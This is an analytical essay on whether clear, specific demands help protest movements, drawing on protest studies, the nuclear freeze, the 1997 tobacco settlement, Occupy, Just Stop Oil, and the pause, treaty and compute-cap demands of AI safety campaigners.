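Gamson's data cover whole groups over many years. *Loud and Clear* (Fassiotto and Soule, 2017) instead studies protests, using data on American women's protests from 1961 to 1995. Fassiotto and Soule treat a protest as a signal to lawmakers about what citizens want. Earlier research had concentrated on the strength of that signal, which can come from the size of the crowd. They also considered its clarity, and argued that lawmakers respond more to a protest with a focused message.

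Fassiotto and Soule's idea of clarity comes from research on "category spanning", according to Wouters and Walgrave's *Demonstrating Power* (2017). Audiences find it harder to place something that fits several categories. On that logic, a march for equal pay sends a clearer signal than a march for equal pay, nuclear disarmament and lower farm prices. Fassiotto and Soule confirmed that stronger signals had more effect and found that clearer ones did too.

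This is better evidence than a set of famous victories, because the data cover more than three decades of protests, most of which few people now remember. But they measure only focus, which is one part of legibility. A march only for "women's liberation" would be focused without making a clear demand. Records of protests that old also usually come from newspapers, and a reporter may have made a march seem more focused than it was, or less focused by picking out its oddest banner.

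Fassiotto and Soule conclude that focused protests are more likely to "impact policy", but they studied congressional attention, which often doesn't lead to policy change. Climate Emergency Fund funds protest, so it has an incentive to report that protest works. Yet its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* cites studies by Johnson and by Olzak and Soule in which protest had much less effect once an issue had reached the political agenda, and little impact on final policy. For example, McAdam and Su found that large demonstrations during the Vietnam War led Congress to vote on the war more often, but had a neutral or negative effect on whether the peace side won.

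Other studies do find an effect on laws. The same review reports that in Belgium between 1993 and 2000, each additional nonviolent demonstration on an issue was associated with a 0.8% rise in how often ministers discussed it and a 1% rise in the number of laws passed on it. For American environmental law between 1960 and 1998, each additional protest reported in the *New York Times* raised the likelihood of legislation by 1.2%. These figures are averages over protests of all kinds, and a law passed on an issue may not be the one the protesters wanted.

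### An experiment on Belgian politicians

Wouters and Walgrave avoided some of these problems by using made-up protests. Between March and May 2015, their team visited 269 Belgian politicians, 251 of them members of parliament and the rest ministers or party leaders. That was 65% of those they had contacted, a very high rate for politicians. At the end of a longer survey, each politician watched two fictional television reports, about a minute long, of a demonstration in Brussels for better treatment of undocumented migrants.

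The sociologist Charles Tilly had argued that protesters impress people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and the researchers varied each of the four:

- Numbers: the march drew either more than 5,000 people, which was more than expected, or about 500, which was fewer than expected.
- Unity: everyone had come with the same "crystal clear" message about asylum policy, or some wanted a clearer asylum policy while others marched for peace in Syria.
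- Worthiness: the march was calm, or it ended with broken shop windows and arrests.
- Commitment: this was the second march in a row with another planned for the following week, or the organisers had no further plans.

They also varied how diverse the marchers were, which made no significant difference. Each politician's second report was the opposite of the first on every feature. After each report, the politician answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. Wouters and Walgrave averaged the answers in pairs to measure how much the protest stood out, how far the politician agreed with the demonstrators, and whether the politician would consider acting, for example by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how much each feature raised the scores, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects (p < 0.05).

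| Feature of the protest | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the protesters | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | +0.35* | +0.28* | +0.44* |
| Unity | +0.28* | +0.35* | +0.35* |
| Worthiness | +0.03 | +0.38* | +0.12 |
| Commitment | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

Only numbers and unity raised all three scores. The differences between them are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Both effects are small compared with the effect of politicians' existing views. Someone from a left-wing party with fully pro-asylum views would score about 8.6 for agreement, and someone from a right-wing party with fully anti-asylum views about 2.4. A march with all four features raised average agreement from 5.3 to 6.4. The effects seem to hold across the political spectrum, though. The researchers ran 48 tests of whether any feature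 worked better on some kinds of politician than on others, and found nothing significant.

Wouters and Walgrave never compared a vague demand with a precise one, so their experiment does not show that clear demands work. Every report opened with the same demand, for a more humane asylum policy, clearer criteria for legal residence, and a shorter and clearer procedure. Most of this would fail the tests for a legible demand, because a minister could call almost any reform "more humane". The politicians preferred a united march to a divided one, but both marches made the same vague demand.

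Politicians seem to have reacted badly to the divided march because its messages were mixed, rather than because they disliked the extra demand, since hardly anyone in Belgian politics opposed peace in Syria. It is less certain why mixed messages had this effect. Wouters and Walgrave suggest that they puzzle politicians, and also that unity is a sign of a well-organised group, which could campaign against a politician or be a useful partner in a deal. Only the first explanation is about clarity, and the experiment can't separate the two.

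The design has other weaknesses. The large march was larger than expected, so surprise may explain some of the effect of its size. The researchers told the politicians that the two demonstrations had "developed differently", which may have prompted them to give different scores. Nobody checked what the politicians did afterwards, and the researchers admit that people, certainly including politicians, don't always do what they say they intend.

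Wouters and Walgrave asked for replications in other countries, on other issues and with other versions of the four features. Later reviews give unity only cautious support. Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, which summarizes one of them, lists "a clear, consistent message or showing a unified front" among the factors with limited evidence. Climate Emergency Fund cites the Belgian experiment for the value of unity. Its review is inconsistent, because it warns readers about studies that test reactions to invented protests, many of which find that disruptive tactics backfire, but counts the Belgian experiment as evidence that protest works.

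Experts sound more confident than the evidence allows. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics' top two answers for what threatens a movement from within were infighting and a "lack of clear political objectives". Their judgement deserves some weight because they know many campaigns that no dataset covers, though they may know the famous successful campaigns best.

### Do clear demands lead to success, or follow from it?

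A group with a winnable goal may find it easier to write a clear demand. The anti-smoking group GASP, for example, proposed a precise ordinance because it had chosen to approach Berkeley's council, which might agree, before the state.

Clear demands can appear to help even when they make no difference, as an invented example shows. Imagine 100 campaigns with winnable goals and 100 without. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, however they word their demands. Suppose also that 80 campaigns in the first group make clear demands, compared with 20 in the second. Then 50 of the 100 campaigns with clear demands succeed (48 plus 2), and 20 of the 100 with unclear demands do (12 plus 8). A researcher would find that campaigns with clear demands succeed two and a half times as often.

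Researchers can adjust for how winnable a goal is only if they can measure it, and they often can't. *The Efficacy Of Protest* compares four campaigns by one animal rights group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and fur shops. The group's tactics, organisation and political surroundings were similar in all four, but some campaigns got much further than others, presumably because of something about the issues themselves. Differences in cost similarly make it hard to compare the campaigns for cage-free eggs and the Better Chicken Commitment.

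The Belgian experiment avoids this problem because the researchers, not the protesters, decided which marches were united. But it measures opinions in the minute after a news report, while Gamson measured what groups won.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Fassiotto and Soule, like Wouters and Walgrave, attribute their results to politicians' interest in what voters want. That explanation fits campaigns for AI laws or a state moratorium on data centres. It fits Stop the AI Race much less well, since the group addresses chief executives, whom protesters can't vote out. A united march might still affect them through their staff or the press, but these studies don't estimate that effect.

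There is some reason to expect protests to have larger effects on AI than on asylum. Wouters and Walgrave studied asylum, an issue on which Belgian politicians already had firm opinions, and they think protests about newer issues have more room to change minds. But a review by Amenta and colleagues, cited by Climate Emergency Fund, found that movements have trouble with military matters and with issues where a lot of money or political power is at stake, and frontier AI is in both categories. The review also found that 50 of 54 movements studied in leading journals had some positive effect on policy, and that the effect was moderate or strong for 38 of them. Many of the 54 were huge movements like labour and civil rights, which probably makes the overall success rate look higher.

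The February 2026 march in London, where PauseAI and Pull the Plug had different demands, looks a little like the divided march in the Belgian reports, but both London demands were about AI, whereas peace in Syria and asylum rules were different subjects. If the Belgian estimates did apply, a single message would have impressed politicians slightly more, and a much larger crowd would have had about the same effect. The estimates don't show which an organiser should choose when keeping to one message means losing a second group's supporters. The studies also don't suggest that every organisation in a movement should ask for the same thing. Fuller reports some evidence that movements do better with a range of groups and strategies, so a movement might benefit from variety overall and also from keeping each march to one message.

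Gamson's findings on groups that tried to displace their opponents may be more useful to AI campaigners. A permanent ban on frontier models would end the main business of a company that exists to build them, so its managers would probably resist it much as factory owners resisted a takeover by the workers. A pause that starts only when rivals also pause would leave every company in place. Judging by Gamson's American groups, which were active before 1945, the pause should be easier to win, even though a ban is simpler to state. But those groups mostly faced opponents inside one country, and AI campaigners need rivals in several countries to stop together.

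## What happens when a demand is diluted, packaged or missing?

Besides granting or refusing a demand, a target can accept a looser version, as the House of Representatives did with the nuclear freeze in 1983, or offer a package that includes something it wants in return, as the cigarette companies did in 1997. Occupy Wall Street made no demand, so its targets had nothing to accept or refuse. Just Stop Oil made a very specific demand, and a British government later adopted much of it.

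### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought they should ask both countries to stop. She told the groups that if they did this, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980. It proposed that both superpowers *freeze* their nuclear arsenals at the current level by halting the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She chose the wording to attract people who weren't experts, explaining in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that "it had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

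The freeze campaign answered the usual objection to disarmament by asking both the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, notes that governments had turned back earlier movements fairly easily by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of nuclear-armed enemies. Under a freeze, American limits would take effect only when similar Soviet limits did, so a voter who distrusted Moscow could support it.

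Many did. Voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed the idea in November 1980. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York against the arms race, and that autumn freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on one. (The Freeze AI Now campaign cites 1982 as its model.)

The bilateral wording also made the demand harder to grant, because two governments had to agree and American voters could pressure only one of them. Congress could only urge the president to negotiate a freeze, so the movement's allies introduced a resolution, which other members could amend.

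The first attempt failed in August 1982, when the House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute that supported large reductions in both arsenals instead of a freeze, as Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* records. Supporters tried again the next year. *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, a news report from March 1983, describes a resolution that kept the movement's order of an immediate freeze followed by negotiated reductions. The House debated it for 42 hours on six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*.

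The non-binding resolution that passed on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, was much looser than Forsberg's *Call*. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it told negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze and also to decide "when and how" to achieve one. It excluded submarines and made everything subject to keeping the two sides' overall nuclear capabilities equal. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that just before the final vote, President Reagan's supporters added a clause that would cancel any freeze if the reductions he favoured did not follow within a specified time.

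The freeze's own allies in Congress were partly responsible for this. They had used "decide when and how" in their 1982 resolution, presumably to attract colleagues who liked the word "freeze" more than the idea of stopping at once. Both sides could welcome the resulting text. Reuters treated the vote as a victory for the movement and a defeat for Reagan. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" but the amendment on reductions "especially welcome". In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

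Meyer thinks movements naturally form around demands that fit on a placard, and that they "often falter when filling in the details below the big demand". A crowd calling for a freeze can't supervise the negotiation and enforcement of an arms treaty, so the details pass to politicians, who may use "freeze" to mean something else. He also blames the American system of government, which tends to scatter and absorb challengers by giving them many official places to take part. Once officials appear to be managing a problem, people see less reason to march.

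The simple demand made a broad coalition possible, but that breadth was also a weakness. *Peace through strength* (Peterson, 2011) describes how the White House used abortion and school prayer to try to separate conservative Christians who supported the freeze from the liberal, secular activists who ran the campaign. By 1984 it was easy for a Democrat to endorse the freeze. Walter Mondale, the party's presidential candidate, did so and lost 49 states.

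Meyer argues that the movement nonetheless changed arms control. Officials seldom credit protesters, so he looks for changes in policy that are hard to explain without them. Reagan's administration came into office talking about being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, but under pressure from the movement Reagan came to describe such a war as unwinnable. The administration returned to arms control talks. The government also built fewer MX missiles and B-1 bombers than it had planned, partly because of campaigns against them. In *Peace Movements and Policy*, Cortright (2024), who led the peace group SANE in those years, also counts stopping the MX among the movement's successes.

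There is a fairly good case that the movement affected what Reagan said and the return to talks, because the talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, when the movement was near its peak. The main rival explanation is that Reagan sincerely hated nuclear weapons and would have sought reductions anyway, but both causes could easily have contributed. Meyer's larger claim, that renewed arms control gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for the reforms that ended the Cold War, is much harder to establish. Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983 when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and American military spending kept rising. The treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles came only in 1987, long after the marches had shrunk.

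Partial success can also protect what campaigners oppose. After a mass movement against nuclear testing, the superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. Meyer points out that the number of tests then rose as testing continued underground. The treaty addressed the public's main worry, radioactive fallout, while the arms race continued.

### The 1997 tobacco settlement

The freeze campaign agreed on a demand, which Congress then loosened. When the cigarette companies offered to bargain, anti-smoking groups had not agreed on what they would accept.

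In April 1996 the historian Richard Kluger proposed a peace plan in the *New York Times Magazine*. Congress would protect tobacco companies from all present and future lawsuits over harm from smoking. In return, the companies would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), much larger warnings, limits on marketing to young people and a doubled federal cigarette tax. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who had worked on tobacco for more than 35 years, recalls in *Smoke in Their Eyes* that the plan startled him. He had never imagined that the companies would accept such terms, because they usually tried to "give an inch to gain a decade". He found the idea of protecting them from lawsuits galling, but no victim had won any money in thirty years of litigation.

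The states' lawsuits gave the tobacco companies a new reason to bargain. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) report that when news of secret talks came out in the summer of 1996, anti-smoking groups united to condemn them. A second round of talks became public in April 1997, along with the news that Matthew Myers, of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, was advising the states' attorneys general. In the Frontline interview *Matthew Myers*, he says he had told the heads of the big health organisations that they needed a set of principles, because politicians would ignore groups that could only say no. When he told some of them about the talks, they asked him to carry on while they worked out who else should take part. The talks became public less than two weeks later.

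Under the deal announced on 20 June 1997, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and commit to cutting youth smoking by 60% in ten years. Pending lawsuits would end, and the companies' future liability would be limited. Supporters and opponents could disagree even about what the deal contained. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), which favoured compromise, lists FDA regulation as one of the gains, while Multinational Monitor, which opposed the deal, says it would have curtailed the FDA's authority.

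Supporters argued that the right to sue was worth little, since the industry had lost only one case in nearly forty years. They also argued that a settlement could force changes in how companies operated that no court would order. Myers says he neither signed nor endorsed the agreement. He did call it a flawed agreement but the best opportunity for change the movement had ever had.

Opponents of the deal thought the courts were beginning to turn against the industry. Stanton Glantz, wary of legislatures after earlier fights over smoke-free bars, also thought Congress was the worst place for the fight because the industry had more power there than anywhere else. In Frontline's *Dr. Stanton Glantz*, he estimates that smoking cost the country at least $100 billion a year in health care and lost wages. The deal would bring in about $12 billion a year, or only about $5 billion after the companies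 deducted it from their taxes, so he called it "five cents on the dollar". He preferred to keep many lawsuits going in many states, each under its own rules.

By the autumn the tobacco control movement had split into two coalitions. One, ENACT, included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. It wanted "comprehensive, sustainable, effective, well-funded" national legislation. For months it took no public position on protecting tobacco companies from lawsuits, and then it said it would judge any bill as a whole. The other was Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which grew to more than 350 organisations, most of them state and local. It opposed any special legal protection for the industry.

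Save Lives had by far the clearer demand, because anyone could read a bill and see whether it limited lawsuits. But the demand covered only what Congress should leave out. According to Washington Monthly, Glantz and his allies wanted to bankrupt the industry and distrusted any federal deal, while other opponents, such as the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler, wanted a much stronger federal law. Clear opposition to one clause could unite these people without settling what they would accept.

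Senator John McCain's 1998 bill would have given the tobacco companies less than the original deal. It would have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 a pack over five years and capped the companies' liability at $6.5 billion a year. The companies turned against it and spent $40 million on advertising that called it a "tax and spend" bill. An amendment to remove the legal protections survived an attempt to kill it. Some of the senators who supported the amendment opposed the protections, while others hoped it would sink the bill. The bill's supporters couldn't get the 60 votes needed to end the debate, and Republican leaders withdrew it in June. Both coalitions publicly condemned its defeat, but Bloch and colleagues report that some people in Save Lives were privately relieved.

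That November, 46 states settled with the companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had already settled for $36 billion, so the total was about two-thirds of the sum in the 1997 deal. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) notes that states could spend the money with few limits. Washington Monthly says they mostly used it to fill potholes and budget gaps.

Pertschuk concluded that the movement's leaders, "heroes all, nonetheless blew the opportunity of a lifetime". Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, replied by comparing the 1997 terms with what had happened since. They found that, FDA regulation aside, campaigners had won many of the same policies and several that went further. Both accounts come from interested parties. Pertschuk was a friend and defender of Myers, and Glantz was judging the outcome of his own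 side's refusal. Bloch, an officer of Save Lives, and Daynard, who had represented people suing the industry, also had a stake.

Glantz's side has the stronger argument on the policies that states and courts could deliver. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota got money without giving the companies any protection from later lawsuits, and Minnesota also got new marketing rules and millions of industry documents. But only Congress could give the FDA clear power over tobacco, and it didn't do so until 2009. Even then, *Compromise or Capitulation* criticized advocates for accepting terms from years earlier, when they expected Republicans to dominate government, instead of asking for more after the 2008 election. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier law would have saved, because nobody knows how well the 1997 version would have worked.

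The movement's split may not have decided the vote. Bloch and colleagues admit that the bill may have been bound to fail in that Congress and against so much industry money, though they count the disunity as a "distinctly negative factor". But the lack of agreed terms had already done visible harm before the vote. The companies and the states' lawyers wrote the first version of the package, and the health groups spent a year arguing with one another about whether to accept it.

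### Occupy Wall Street

The occupation of Zuccotti Park in New York began on 17 September 2011, after a call from *Adbusters*, a Canadian anti-consumerist magazine. It had asked readers what their "one demand" should be, and suggested a presidential commission to end the influence of money on politicians. The occupiers never chose a single demand. Their general assembly, which made decisions by consensus, published a long list of grievances against corporations on 29 September. A working group proposed demanding a huge public jobs programme, but the assembly didn't adopt the proposal. Police cleared the park on 15 November.

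Some participants defended the lack of a demand on principle. The anthropologist David Graeber, who helped plan the occupation, argued that making a demand of the authorities means recognising their right to decide. He wanted the camp to show people another way of making decisions. The philosopher Judith Butler argued that a list of demands would reduce a complaint about the whole economic order to a few items that officials could grant without changing that order. A more practical argument was that "We are the 99 percent" could include both indebted students and laid-off builders, who might have disagreed about any particular bill.

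Graeber's argument works for people who want to replace the government. It's less persuasive to the many supporters who wanted the government to tax the rich or regulate banks, because they thought it had the authority. The harshest criticism from the left came in 2012, when the writer Thomas Frank accused the movement of treating the occupation as an end in itself. He contrasted it with the right-wing Tea Party, which had moved from protests to electing members of Congress.

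Occupy did affect public debate. The sociologists Sarah Gaby and Neal Caren concluded from newspaper coverage that the protests had changed how the press discussed inequality, and President Obama made inequality the subject of a major speech in December 2011. The effect on policy was much smaller. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had opposed extending a tax on high earners but agreed to a new top rate the same month. The protests probably made that easier, though the state also had a budget gap to fill. Congress passed no major law in response.

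The clearest gain that people link to Occupy came through a campaign with a specific wage demand. In November 2012 fast-food workers in New York went on strike for $15 an hour and a union, and a large service workers' union provided money and organisers. In 2016 New York and California passed laws to phase in a $15 minimum wage. Occupy probably helped by making low pay a bigger public issue, but the strikers gave employers and legislators a figure to accept or reject. The comparison doesn't prove that a demand would have saved Occupy, because the strikers also had union backing and higher minimum wages were already popular.

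### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil began its campaign in Britain in early 2022, demanding that the government stop all new licences and consents for fossil fuel projects. This is close to a model demand by the tests of legibility. It fits in a sentence, British ministers control the licensing of North Sea oil and gas, and anyone can see whether they have opened a new round. The distinction between licences and consents turned out to matter. A licence lets a company explore an area, but the company needs a further consent to develop a field.

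Supporters blocked oil terminals, threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and stopped traffic on London's orbital motorway. The Conservative government did the opposite of what they asked, opening a new licensing round in October 2022, and in 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised hundreds of licences. The opposition Labour Party promised to keep existing licences but issue no new ones to explore new fields, and it won the July 2024 election.

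By then, Just Stop Oil had moved on to a much bigger demand, an international treaty to end the extraction and burning of fossil fuels by 2030. In March 2025 it announced it would stop its protests. It said its original demand was now government policy and called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history.

The claim was largely true of licences but not of consents. Labour had not ruled out approving development at fields that already had a licence, such as Rosebank, west of Shetland. In November 2025 the government confirmed that it would not license exploration of new fields, but it also allowed for some further drilling at or near existing ones. So even a campaign with a very clear demand could overstate what it had won by dropping half of the original wording. Still, an outsider could check the claim fairly easily, which nobody could have done with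 the House's freeze resolution.

It is harder to judge how much of the licensing policy Just Stop Oil caused. Labour made its promise while the protests were most prominent, but other groups had opposed new North Sea fields for years, and in 2021 the International Energy Agency had published a route to net zero emissions that needed no new fields. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, repeatedly criticised the protesters, but they may still have had some influence, since politicians have good reasons to deny giving in to disruption. Just Stop Oil also pointed to court rulings against new projects, but other campaigners had brought those cases.

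The best direct evidence concerns public opinion. A review by Climate Emergency Fund, which helped to pay for Just Stop Oil, cites a study by Ostarek and colleagues that polled the British public before and after a wave of the group's protests in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. That suggests the protests helped the wider movement a little, but support for Friends of the Earth isn't support for ending licences, and the poll can't show why the Labour Party adopted that policy. The review also cites a study by Temper and colleagues of several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world, which found that movements got what they demanded in 18% of the cases against oil and gas extraction. By that measure, Just Stop Oil did better than most campaigns of its kind. The most likely explanation is that Labour, then the main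 opposition party, had its own reasons to adopt the policy and went on to win an election, while the protests added some pressure at the right time.

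## What have AI safety campaigns asked for?

AI safety campaigners have asked chief executives, legislators, presidents and, in September 2026, the mayor of San Francisco for about a dozen different things, whereas Just Stop Oil began by asking one government for one decision. Some of the AI safety demands would stop or slow the training of frontier models, and others would let it continue under new rules. Campaigners often agree on the general direction but differ over who should act, what should trigger a measure, how long it should last and what should end it.

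### The six-month pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that made "pause" the movement's best-known word. The letter, which has 31,810 signatures, called on every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Work on less powerful systems could continue.

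The open letter calling for a pause was more specific than most petitions. It named a target, a starting date, a minimum length and a fallback, but its scope was less clear. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it didn't give a figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to rely on outside estimates.

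It was also unclear when the pause would end. The letter set a minimum of six months. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments, described a pause lasting until the labs had protocols that made their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which could have taken years. The institute expected the governance work to take more than six months, but it also reassured critics that rivals could not catch up in so short a time, an argument that holds only if the pause is short.

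Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter understated how serious the situation was. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The main argument for a smaller demand is that a target is more likely to grant it, but the labs did not grant this one. On 30 May, Future of Life Institute (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". It did claim some indirect effects, such as UNESCO using the letter to urge governments to adopt UNESCO's principles on AI ethics.

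### PauseAI's global treaty

PauseAI adopted the demand for a pause but directed it mainly at governments, because it expects that no country or company would stop for long while others continue. It encourages individual countries to start immediately and singles out the United States and California, where nearly all the leading companies are based. Its main goal is a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations.

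The treaty would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each new model would need the agency's approval before release, based on *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Training runs above a certain size would also need approval, and PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example threshold. That is a thousandth of the parameter count in PauseAI's definition of "more powerful than GPT-4", and models that small can run on a phone. The approval rule could therefore reach many ordinary projects, although the pause itself would affect only a few companies.

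PauseAI proposes to catch cheats by tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, monitoring electricity use, and inspecting data centres and chip factories. It thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

The pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that if it has none, nobody should ever train these systems. Someone who supports the pause might therefore be supporting a permanent ban. The proposal would also outlaw training on copyrighted material, and it suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and improvements in computer hardware. These last two measures would restrict academics and chip designers who have never trained a frontier model.

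The main demand in PauseAI's proposal became less precise over time. In October 2024, the proposal called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". By February 2025, it covered "the most powerful general AI systems" and described the pause as temporary. The new wording won't sound dated as GPT-4 falls further behind, but it doesn't make clear to a new reader which models are covered.

At its February 2026 march in London, PauseAI's British branch also made a much smaller demand, calling on the chief executives of leading AI companies to support a pause publicly. Each of them could do this in an afternoon, and PauseAI (2026) described it as a first step towards binding international regulation.

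### A promise that depends on rivals

Stop the AI Race tried to write a demand that a chief executive could grant without falling behind competitors. It grew out of a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025, where protesters asked the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, to back a conditional pause. By March 2026 the group had extended this to every major lab, asking each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing "if every other lab does the same" (SFist, 2026). By July the condition had become "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Financial Express, 2026).

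The added words seem meant to answer likely objections. "Major" stops a tiny company from blocking everyone else, "in the world" makes clear that Chinese companies count, and "credibly" rules out empty promises. But people could argue over which labs are major and what would count as credible. The demand also has no duration or end condition. SFist complained that the group wasn't explicit about what it wanted to accomplish during a pause, and said it seemed impossible to get all the Chinese companies to agree.

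The demand is easy to grant because a company doesn't have to do anything until the condition is met. This is also its main weakness, since a chief executive who feels sure that some rival will never stop can promise without expecting to have to act. Still, if several companies made the promise, none could keep claiming that its competitors were unwilling to stop. Campaigners could then concentrate on how to check that everyone had stopped.

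Two of the targets have given sympathetic answers. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he replied "I think so". The Anthropic Institute, a research body at Anthropic, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That expectation also depends on somebody first building systems that let developers check on one another. Sloan quoted the passage and saw the spirit of the protesters' demand in it, but expecting to pause is weaker than committing to it. The group had pointed out that in February Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

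Other campaigners would make a pause depend on how dangerous AI is instead of on what rivals do. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* introduces a treaty under which countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judged its risks unacceptable. This has a clearer trigger than an open-ended pause, since an institute could announce its finding. But the institutes would need enough access to the models to judge the risks, and they might disagree about what is acceptable.

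### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered 134,015 signatures. Its supporters include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

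The 2023 letter specified a number of months and a named model, while the statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Conditions fit the worry better because no one knows how long the safety research will take. But the statement doesn't specify who should impose the ban, who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether a poll or a vote would show public buy-in. A company would also struggle to know whether it was complying because, as with PauseAI's capability criterion, it would have to predict what a model could do. Supporters could reply that a statement of principle doesn't need those details and that lawmakers can add them, as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have to.

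MIRI has tried to supply many of the details. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by MIRI researcher Aaron Scher (2025), explains that the institute wants a treaty to gain time to work out how to develop AI safely. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. In November 2025 MIRI published a full draft treaty, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

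These numbers make the draft much easier to apply than the Statement on Superintelligence, but much harder to turn into a slogan. The restrictions on research are the least precise part, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Scher admits that telling benign AI from dangerous AI would be one of the hard parts of checking compliance.

By late 2026, Stop the AI Race was also making demands of governments. On 14 November it held rallies in about twenty cities, and some 150 people attended the one in San Francisco. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that the protesters wanted Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen the following Thursday, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Clémence Peyrot, who runs PauseAI's French branch, told reporters at the Paris march that companies couldn't be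 trusted to guarantee people's safety. That is a reason to prefer a treaty to the company promises that Stop the AI Race had demanded in the spring and summer.

The new demand had two named targets and a date. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, but Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

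### Caps on training compute

A compute cap defines the pause with a numerical limit on computation. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap in 2023, before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Miotti's revised proposal in *Taking control* (2025) keeps the original limit of 10^24 FLOP. PauseAI's threshold is ten times higher, so a developer could exceed Miotti's cap while complying with PauseAI's.

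The proposal has two thresholds. Nobody could train a model above the higher one, the cap itself, except an international research body that Miotti calls MAGIC. Between the lower "danger threshold" and the cap, companies could train a model if they convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. They could do as they liked below the danger threshold, for which Miotti gives no figure. Setting the cap too high would let companies build dangerous systems, and setting it too low would hold up safe ones. (The paper states these two risks the wrong way round.)

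The cap isn't quite a ban, because MAGIC's scientists would study how to control advanced AI and could build it once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe. Some people who fear superintelligence might reasonably object to giving one organisation a monopoly on it. Miotti answers that a single project has no reason to race.

Miotti expects one major country to begin with a national cap, then set up a register of large training runs and a "kill switch", an arrangement for quickly ordering companies to halt a run or withdraw a model. Governments would practise using the kill switch, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. That drill is one of the movement's clearest proposals, since millions of people would notice it.

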